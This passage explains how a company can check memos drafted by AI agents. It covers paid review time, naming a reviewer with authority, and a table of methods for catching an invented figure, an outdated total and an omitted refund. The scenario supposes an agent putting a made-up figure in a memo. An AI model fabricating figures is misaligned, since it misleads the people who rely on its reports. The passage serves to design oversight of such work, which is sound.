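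Companies can also set aside time for review, because a manager who bears only half the loss from an error will stop checking sooner than the company would like. If the company counts 12 minutes of review as part of every memo, the manager has less to gain by skipping it. But the review can become a formality, since a timesheet shows that someone spent 12 minutes on a memo but not whether they opened the files.

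Naming a reviewer prevents everyone from assuming that someone else has checked, and saves five recipients from each checking the same figures. The reviewer needs the authority to send work back and enough time to use it. Otherwise they may be blamed for decisions they can't really influence, a problem Woods described in 1985. The safety lead in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues had that authority, but the experiment used teams of agents, and its results may not apply to teams of people.

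### Which methods would catch the memo's errors

The methods differ most in how they deal with the superseded total and the missing refund:

| Method | A: invented figure | B: superseded total | C: missing refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | If the agent marks it | Unlikely | No |
| Exact citations | Yes, because no passage supports it | Only if the reader notices the date | No |
| Signed tool records | Yes, if a program compares the figures | No | No, but they can show that the agent never searched the email |
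| Questions before the work | Unlikely | If the agent asks about forecasts | If it asks about unrecorded refunds |
| Official, ranked sources | If they include the customer's revenue | Yes | Only if they include the email |
| Automatic test against the accounts | If the accounts list revenue by customer | Yes | No |
| Checks at each step | If a file failed to open | If one compares file dates | No |
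| Second model with only the memo | Unlikely | No | No |
| Second model that can search the files | Probably | Probably | Only if it searches the email |
| Full audit of this memo | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The invented figure is the easiest to catch, because any attempt to trace it to a source will fail. Catching the superseded total requires looking beyond the file the agent used.

Exact citations and official sources could together save most of the time the manager spends checking for false and outdated statements. Comparing statements with their sources would take 20 minutes instead of 80, and confirming that ten files are current might take five instead of 30. That would reduce the total for these two checks from 110 minutes to 25, but the search for omissions would still take 150 minutes.

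A standing instruction is the easiest way to check for the refund. Every quarter, the agent or a named reviewer could ask the sales team about refunds that aren't in the accounts yet and search the mailbox for the word "refund", which takes about five minutes. Accountants can write that instruction because they have seen refunds go unrecorded. If nobody has seen a kind of omission before, it usually takes an audit or a complaint to reveal the first case.
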